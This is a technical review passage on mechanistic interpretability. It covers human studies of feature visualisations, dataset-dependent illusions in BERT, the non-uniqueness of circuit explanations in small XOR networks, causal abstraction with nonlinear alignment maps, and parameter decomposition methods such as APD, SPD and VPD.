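*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task that should suit optimised images better. Supporters of these images argue that they isolate the cause of an activation better than photographs do. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants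 had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

The researchers recruited 323 online workers and also did the task themselves:

| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | about 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66–67% |
| No images | 60% |
| Fixed rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |

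The optimised images helped, but no more than photographs did, and people using them scored only about four percentage points higher than a rule that ignores the unit. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since the two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers. The task was limited because a square patch can cover several features at once, and the choice was harder for some units because the two patches had similar effects. The results still count against the claim that optimised images show causes more precisely than photographs.

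### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with nine image networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants to test whether larger networks or more training data had made single units easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it might store fewer features in each.

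They found no such improvement. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Two of the newer designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, did worse. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers made no optimised images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Optimised images were more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary one, which fits the idea that some optimised images are unclear because they exploit the same weaknesses as adversarial examples.

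The 80% score suggests that people understand how most units respond to extreme photographs, but it doesn't cover less extreme ones. For two networks, the researchers kept the reference images the same but replaced the strongest and weakest test photographs with slightly less extreme ones. At the strong end, these came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were optimised images. Yet the new photographs at the strong end still activated the unit more than nearly all others did. In a collection of a million, only about 10,000 lie above the 99th percentile.

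The harder photographs may have activated the unit for a different reason than the references did, in which case the references could not have helped. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the units' activations, which might have indicated different kinds of behaviour, but found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes a sudden change of meaning less likely but does not rule it out, because responses to cats and to cars can overlap in a single smooth distribution. Whatever the cause, the usual pictures are a poor guide to what a unit responds to across most of its activation range. A high score on the easy task also did not reliably predict a high score on the harder one, so one could not rely on the units that had seemed clearest.

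### Single units compared with directions

Poor results for single units may be due to the units rather than the pictures. If a layer stores its learned features in directions that combine many units, the top photographs for one unit will be a mixture, and the top photographs for a direction should be easier to recognise.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing this on people for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that chooses whichever test image looks more like the references, using another network to measure the similarity.

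They compared the program's choices with the human answers from the nine-network study. Agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was weaker in later layers. They then studied a smaller case, an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and found directions by clustering the layer's activations. The top images for these directions resembled one another more than the top images for single units did. Adding two units together usually made the top images less alike, but for some pairs the top images were more alike than those for either unit alone.

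This is modest evidence about human understanding, because the program only roughly imitates people and no participants judged the directions. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between directions and single units in untrained networks. A coherent set of top images may therefore come partly from the structure of the photographs and the network's design, and need not represent anything the network has learned.

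*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) reports more recent evidence from three experiments with 481 participants. For each of 80 units in a network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They used CRAFT, the factorisation method mentioned earlier, to find ten directions in the unit's layer, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs. Participants then completed a version of Borowski and colleagues' task, with photographs for either the single units or the matching directions.

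Colin and colleagues noticed that participants in their first experiment could choose the correct photograph by its category alone. If the strongly activating photographs all show fish and the weakly activating ones all show dogs, a participant can choose the new photograph of a fish without realising that the unit responds to scales. In the other two experiments, they chose weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or related categories, so that knowing the category would help less.

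| Network | Matched categories | Accuracy, single units | Accuracy, directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions did better than single units each time, and the gap in ResNet50 was larger once the categories matched. Accuracy with directions also tended to rise in deeper layers, while accuracy with single units showed no reliable trend. The directions had at least as much estimated influence on the network's answers as the units did, so the gain in clarity did not come from Colin and colleagues choosing directions that the network ignores.

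Which network looked easier to understand also depended on whether people judged single units or directions. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal on single units, but ResNet50 was ahead on directions. Its directions were spread over more units, which may be why the difference did not show up in single units. The finding that newer networks are no easier to understand also came from single units, so it might not hold for directions.

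To pick each direction, the researchers took photographs that already excited one unit and chose the direction that appeared in them most often, so the experiments do not show that a typical direction from a large dictionary is easy to recognise. They report that matching the categories only partly removed the flaw. They used strongly activating photographs, so it is unknown whether people would do better with directions than with single units on moderately activating ones.

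### When the meaning changes with the dataset

Top examples also depend on the dataset they come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the language model BERT on many sentences from several datasets and looked at which ones most activated individual units in its final layer. For unit 221, the top sentences in one dataset were questions about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash among others. Anyone who saw only these would probably call it a unit for songs, but its top sentences in other datasets suggested something else.

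The unit itself had not changed. Suppose its activation is 8 for questions about songs, 9 for dates of battles and 2 for recipes. Songs will come first in a collection of web questions that has songs and recipes but no battles, while battles will come first in an encyclopaedia that has many of them. Merging the two collections doesn't necessarily help, because the battles could fill all the top places and hide the songs. One would also have to look at inputs with lower activations.

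Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the illusion was a general and reproducible property of BERT. They distinguish directions that represent a concept everywhere from directions that seem to do so only within one dataset. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the same study also found some directions with a consistent meaning across datasets, by tracking how word frequency changed as the activation rose.

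Using more varied text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines units that promote a particular next word. It draws its prompts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper argues that such units are also less likely to change meaning, because they tend to predict their associated word whatever the context. But it concedes that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

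### Several lines of evidence

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show how researchers can support a description that no single image could establish. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence that these units respond to curves at particular angles:

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Optimised images contain curves | Curves only happen to accompany the real cause in photographs |
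| Strongly activating photographs contain clear curves, and moderately activating ones contain imperfect curves or slightly different angles | The unit has another common meaning lower in its range |
| The units respond to artificial curves on varied backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | The unit responds to the background, or to any edge |
| As a photograph rotates, one detector's activation falls and its neighbour's rises | The units respond to unrelated things that look alike |
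| The incoming weights combine earlier features in a way that would detect curves | The responses come from some quite different mechanism |

The researchers also built curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, following their account of how the originals work, and these behaved much like the originals. They found that later units for circles, spirals and similar shapes use the curve detectors.

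This evidence is stronger than more optimised images would be, because its parts can fail for different reasons. Photographs show how the units respond to inputs like those the network normally sees, which optimised images may not resemble. Drawn curves help separate the response to a curve from the response to the object it belongs to, which can be hard to do with photographs. Measuring the response at many angles also shows what produces intermediate activations, which the highest activation alone can't show.

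Olah, Cammarata and colleagues accept that the units might still respond to something else in rare cases. Curves are also unusually easy to study, because researchers can draw them and bend or rotate them by exact amounts. Simple arithmetic is similarly easy to test, so researchers could use plots of all 10,000 sums to correct a label suggested by examples from ordinary text. But nobody can list or draw every input that might excite a unit for dog faces.

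## Why knowing what is selected does not fix the computation

Even if every picture of a network's units is accurate, several different computations may fit the pictures. Two tiny networks demonstrate this. Each has two inputs, which are 0 or 1, and the same two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ is active only when both are. One network outputs h₁ − h₂ and the other outputs h₁ − 2h₂:

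| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network with h₁ − h₂ computes OR, which is 1 when at least one input is on. The other computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on.

Every picture of the hidden units is the same for both networks. Both units have the weight image [1, 1], and activation maximisation gives (1, 1) for both. In both networks, h₁ is active for three of the four input pairs, and h₂ for only one of those three. In a graph, h₁ has a positive edge to the output and h₂ a negative one. Only the negative edge's weight differs, at −1 in the OR network and −2 in the XOR network. When both inputs are 1, h₂ therefore reduces the output from 2 to 1 in the OR network and to 0 in the XOR network.

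Ablating h₂ reveals the difference only for the input (1, 1), where it raises the output from 1 to 2 in the OR network and from 0 to 2 in the XOR network. For the other three inputs h₂ is already 0, so ablating it has no effect.

### Receptive fields and projective fields

A neuron's receptive field is the region or pattern of input that drives it. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to compute the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from shaded images. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of visual cortex neurons that researchers commonly took to be edge or bar detectors and had not previously linked to shading.

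Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one cannot deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field without also knowing its "projective field", the connections it makes with neurons at later stages. In the example above, h₂ has the same receptive field in both networks but a different projective field. Their result shows that a network can use units that look like edge detectors for something other than finding edges, though it does not establish that the neurons in the cortex compute curvature.

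*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) raises a broader doubt about methods of this kind. Researchers who don't know how a brain works cannot check whether an analysis of its activity is correct, so Jonas and Kording applied popular neuroscience methods to a classical microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level and where any experiment is possible. They concluded that the methods revealed structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

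Suppose removing one transistor from a chip stops a game from running but leaves a word processor unharmed. The transistor might belong to a circuit for a kind of addition that only the game needs. Calling it a "game transistor" would correctly summarise the experiment but misdescribe what the transistor does. Trained networks differ from designed chips, so methods that fail on chips might do better on networks. But for most trained networks, nobody has the equivalent of a chip's blueprint to check the methods against.

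### What interventions add, and how they can mislead

Intervening on units or features can give evidence about their effects that visualisations cannot, although interventions also have weaknesses. Masking the petal units in NeurFlow, suppressing digit features during addition and amplifying the weekday units all gave such evidence.

Researchers can't choose which units to test by how selective they look. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's class selectivity, meaning its preference for one class of inputs over others, was a poor predictor of its importance for the task. Networks that generalised well also tended to depend less on any single direction, meaning a single unit or a weighted combination of units. Since selective units often give the clearest pictures, a researcher who tests only units with clear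 pictures may miss more important ones. Class selectivity is a narrow measure, though, because a unit that detects curves in photographs of every class would score low on it but could still be very useful.

The size of an effect also depends on how you read the output. Suppose both small networks answer "yes" when the output is above 0.5. Ablating h₂ at (1, 1) then changes the XOR network's answer from "no" to "yes". The OR network still answers "yes", since its output rises from 1 to 2. If you recorded only the answers, you would conclude that h₂ does nothing in the OR network.

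Another part of the network may compensate for an ablation. Suppose unit a has an activation of 1 on some input, unit c computes ReLU(1 − a), and the output is a + c. Normally c is 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from a. Removing a raises c to 1, so the output stays at 1 and a seems to have no effect. Removing both units lowers the output to 0.

Removing parts of a model separately and then together can reveal compensation between them. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with two small pieces of a language model's weights that help it close an angle bracket. The model gave the correct bracket a probability of 0.547, which fell to 0.158 without the first piece, 0.243 without the second, and 0.046 without both. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), fell by 1.9 and 1.3 in the separate removals and by 3.2 in the joint removal. The separate effects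 add up almost exactly to the joint effect, so there is no sign that either piece compensates for the other, although the rest of the model might still compensate for both.

Testing only what happens when two parts are removed together would not be enough, because their effects can cancel out. If the output is 3 + a − b, and a and b are both 5, removing both leaves the output at 3, but removing a alone changes it to −2.

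Interventions can also create activations that no input produces. The inputs to the small networks give only three pairs of hidden activations: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Ablating h₂ at (1, 1) creates a fourth, (2, 0), and makes the OR network output 2, which it never does otherwise. This does no harm here because we know the formula. In a large network, it may be unclear whether the result reflects normal operation or only how the network behaves in a state it does not normally reach.

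*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this problem. Makelov and colleagues had pointed out that interventions can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in normal operation. For example, suppose unit a is 1 for French text and 0 for English, but nothing later in the network reads it. Unit b does feed the output, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. Suppose we then change an English text's activations along the direction (1, 1), which combines the two units equally, to match the value for a French text. The activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is now active, so the model seems to use this direction to pass on the information that a text is French. In fact it does not, because a has no effect on the output and b never carries information about French.

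Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use explanations found by such interventions to predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Someone who only wants to steer the model can use the direction (1, 1), but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answer.

### How many explanations fit one small network

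Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the field's usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, so that they could check every candidate explanation.

They first ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Then they tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, working layer by layer and keeping only interpretations consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

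The unit h₁ from the earlier example shows why a unit can have more than one interpretation. Its activations for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. In the small XOR network, the next step rules out the AND interpretation. h₂ is also an AND gate, so both gates would be off for (0, 0) and (0, 1), even though the network's output differs between these inputs. Larger networks allow more combinations of interpretations, and more of these combinations are consistent with the network's outputs.

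Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that implement it. They judged candidate units by interchange intervention accuracy. To compute it, they ran the network on one input, replaced some activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output matched what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

For example, XOR can be computed as "OR and not AND", with h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND. For the input (0, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Replacing h₂ with its value for (1, 1) changes the XOR network's output to 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as "no". In the algorithm, turning AND on while OR stays on also gives "no", so the network and the algorithm agree. An accuracy of 100% means they agree on every such replacement.

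The researchers tested only two algorithms for XOR on the larger network and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect accuracy. These included mappings for both algorithms, so even this causal test did not determine which one the network used.

They repeated the experiment with two hidden layers of between two and five units each. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because they checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

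Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, so the 45,543 interpretations are not 45,543 different algorithms for computing XOR. Running a circuit on its own shows that it can compute XOR, but not that the complete network relies on it. Their results are still strong evidence against treating a circuit as the model's mechanism just because it reproduces the behaviour.

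Larger models might have fewer valid explanations if they are trained on more tasks. When the researchers trained networks of the same size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four. Adding more gates after that made no statistically significant difference. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the complete network has at least 3,209.

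In these experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. They also consider that a unique explanation may not be needed. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

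### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The ambiguity becomes much worse if researchers can transform the activations freely before looking for the algorithm in them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies this using causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. An alignment map specifies the match. It translates a layer's activations into new variables, the researcher changes some of them, and the map translates the result back.

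Researchers usually restrict this map to be linear, such as a rotation of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that every possible output can be produced from some state of each layer, and that the network has enough units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

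Roughly, an unrestricted map can itself create the match between the network and the algorithm. Since each input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, the map can identify the input, look up the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in one of the new variables. After the researcher changes that variable, the map can look up activations that make the network give the desired answer. The match is then little evidence of what the network does with its activations.

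The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a model had to supply the name "Juana" after a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a flexible nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size.

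The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map, with eight layers, had nearly perfect accuracy before and after that point. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did, and approached perfect accuracy only once training was complete.

A simpler task gave similar results. A small network received two pairs of number lists and had to output "true" only when the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed to become harder to find in the third layer. With nonlinear maps this effect disappeared, so the choice of map partly determined where the algorithm seemed to be. Even in a randomly initialised network, the most flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy.

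Sutter and colleagues tested the maps for the sentence task on names that had not appeared while the maps were being trained, and accuracy was low. The maps had apparently memorised facts about particular names, although they did generalise to unseen examples with familiar names. A match that transfers to new inputs is therefore stronger evidence, but the new inputs need to differ from the training examples in the right way, here by including new names.

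The theorem does not apply to linear maps, but using them assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe this assumption holds for the features in question. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

### Whether learned features are the right parts

Methods based on learned features rely on the same assumption. A strong feature hypothesis is that a layer's activations are just a sum of learned features, each a direction with a fixed meaning, and that the connections between features account for the whole computation. A weaker version is only that many directions correspond to recognisable things. Steering experiments support the weaker version, but they don't show that the features are a complete list of the network's parts.

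Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that sparse dictionaries of directions, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders, have not identified the network's underlying mechanisms. They cite reconstruction errors and the lack of a standard set of features. They also object that the training objective rewards sparsity, which may stop being a good proxy for interpretability if pushed far enough. Dictionaries also don't explain the geometry of the features, meaning how their directions are arranged.

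Geometry could matter for the days of the week, which earlier research found arranged in a circle in GPT-2. A network could work out "three days after Tuesday" by rotating its activations three sevenths of the way round the circle. A dictionary with one feature for each day would need a separate connection for every combination of starting day and shift, or 49 connections for shifts of 0 to 6 days. Someone could use that list of connections to predict every answer correctly without learning that the network was performing a single operation, a rotation.

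Sutter and colleagues add that several studies have found strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Since networks compute nonlinear functions, some of what they represent may not lie along a direction.

Defenders of learned features can reply that there is good reason to expect a network to use directions. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can immediately use information stored along a direction, whereas information stored in a more complicated way needs further processing first. Linear methods have also successfully found concepts in networks and removed them. Sutter and colleagues say that their own results might favour the linear view, because the accuracy of linear maps rose and fell with the model's ability, while nonlinear maps succeeded regardless. But they could not formalise this intuition, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher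 than the model itself, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

Another defence is that a learned feature may be useful if it helps people predict and change what a model does, even if the model has no corresponding part. This is a reasonable defence of learned features as tools, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that these features are the parts the network computes with.

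### Decomposing the parameters

An alternative is to divide up the network's parameters, which for the most part are its weights, instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues treat all the parameters as one long list of numbers and look for simpler lists that add up to it. They call these parameter components. The parts should meet three conditions:

- They add up to the original parameters (faithfulness).
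- Few of them are needed for any one input (minimality).
- Each involves as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity).

For example, take a layer with two inputs, two units and the weights

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 2 |

Taken alone, each unit needs both inputs. But the table of weights is also the sum of two simpler tables. In the first, every weight is 1.5. In the second, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5 for unit 1, and −0.5 and 0.5 for unit 2. The first table's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the second's only on their difference. If the inputs are always equal or opposite, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), only one table matters for any given input, and deleting the other doesn't change the result. Both tables involve both units, so grouping the units could not have separated them.

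The method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then trains the few components that contribute most to reproduce the output on their own. In three toy models whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance, APD recovered the mechanisms with only small errors. One model was the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, another computed more functions than it had units, and the third spread its functions over several layers.

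APD took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for use on larger models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version, SPD, and applied it to slightly larger and more complex models. SPD uses simpler pieces called subcomponents and trains a function to predict which of them matter for each input, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which builds on SPD. At about the same time, Chrisman and colleagues developed a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

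Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey then applied a stricter version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD divided 24 weight matrices into subcomponents that each read one direction and write one direction, like each of the two simpler tables above. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 mattered at each position in a text.

VPD's main innovation is a stricter test of which parts matter. If a subcomponent is unimportant for an input, one should be able to remove it completely or partly, in any combination with other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the output. VPD therefore searches for the combination that changes the output most and trains against it. In the earlier case of 3 + a − b, removing a and b together leaves the output the same, but removing only one of them changes it, so this test counts both as important.

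### Active parts that do not matter

A subcomponent can be strongly active on inputs where it has no importance. One in an attention layer of the model, for example, is strongly active on verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". People who saw a picture of what it selects would probably call it a linking-verb detector. But it usually matters only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "it is unusual" or "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", it is just as active but usually has no importance.

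Attention matches a query from the current word with a key from an earlier word, and their contribution to the attention score is roughly the product of their strengths, so a query of strength 5 and a key of strength 0 contribute 0. The subcomponent is part of the query, and the keys it matches best come from "it", "there" and "here". It therefore helps recognise a construction that involves two words, though its own activation tracks only the second. Because the subcomponent also matches an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, it does not detect the grammatical construction as a linguist would define it.

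VPD also shows that a small, convincing graph can leave out most of a computation. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction. Their graph had six subcomponents when they only required a good result with everything else removed, and 150 when they also required the result to hold under the most damaging partial removals.

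| Graph | Probability of "her" with everything else removed | With random partial removal | With the most damaging partial removal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

In the small graph, one path carries the information that the princess is female to the next word, and another responds to "lost" and favours a pronoun after it. The graph also gives the right answer for "The lady lost her crown". Both paths are also the strongest in the large graph, so this explanation is not wrong. But it seems incomplete, because the six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the complete model does. The model also contains pathways that favour other words, and the small graph includes nothing to suppress them.

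The researchers believe this problem probably affects much of the work that identifies circuits by removing everything else, including many of the sufficiency tests used to support a graph. Their own larger graph is also an incomplete account, since its worst-case probability is well below the model's 0.586, and they did not try to interpret all 150 parts.

The corresponding small graph for "The prince lost his crown" also had six subcomponents, but those carrying information from "prince" were less specific to one gender. When the researchers ran the sentence about the princess through only these six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default. A picture of what "prince" activates could not have shown this, because the evidence comes from how the model treats "princess".

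### How much the decomposition itself can establish

Parameter decomposition keeps information that visualisations of selected features leave out. In the OR and XOR networks, the parts of any faithful decomposition must add up to the actual outgoing weight of −1 or −2. But many sets of parts have the same total, so the choice between them depends on the conditions of minimality and simplicity. The researchers are not sure they have defined simplicity in the best way.

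The language model experiment partly supports the method. VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when the number available ranged from half to four times the original. Transcoders, by contrast, divided their features more finely as they grew. This suggests that VPD's subcomponents depend less on dictionary size than transcoder features do. However, similar counts do not prove that VPD found the same subcomponents each time.

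Another test is how well the model works without the parts that VPD scores as unimportant. When the researchers kept only subcomponents with a predicted importance above zero at each position, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. With all the subcomponents, the figure was 82%, so the parts scored as unimportant had some value collectively. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. Under matched objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, but its performance depended less on being tested with the objective it was trained on.

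The worst-case test also depends on how thoroughly it searches for damaging removals. The divergence between the outputs of the decomposed and original models was 0.83 after 20 search steps (0 means identical) and 25.3 after 160. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey do not think perfect robustness is necessarily desirable, but the October 2026 version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the decomposition as less robust than they would like. It also notes that their function for predicting importance mostly treats a subcomponent as either important or unimportant.

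Editing the weights is a more practical check, because changing a correctly identified part should have a predictable effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used its subcomponents to alter how the model predicts emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project, fine-tuned the same model through selected subcomponents and got better results after switching to a single one whose label mentioned only German. These examples are encouraging but few. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers said that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but the largest model in their experiments had 67 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 Small.
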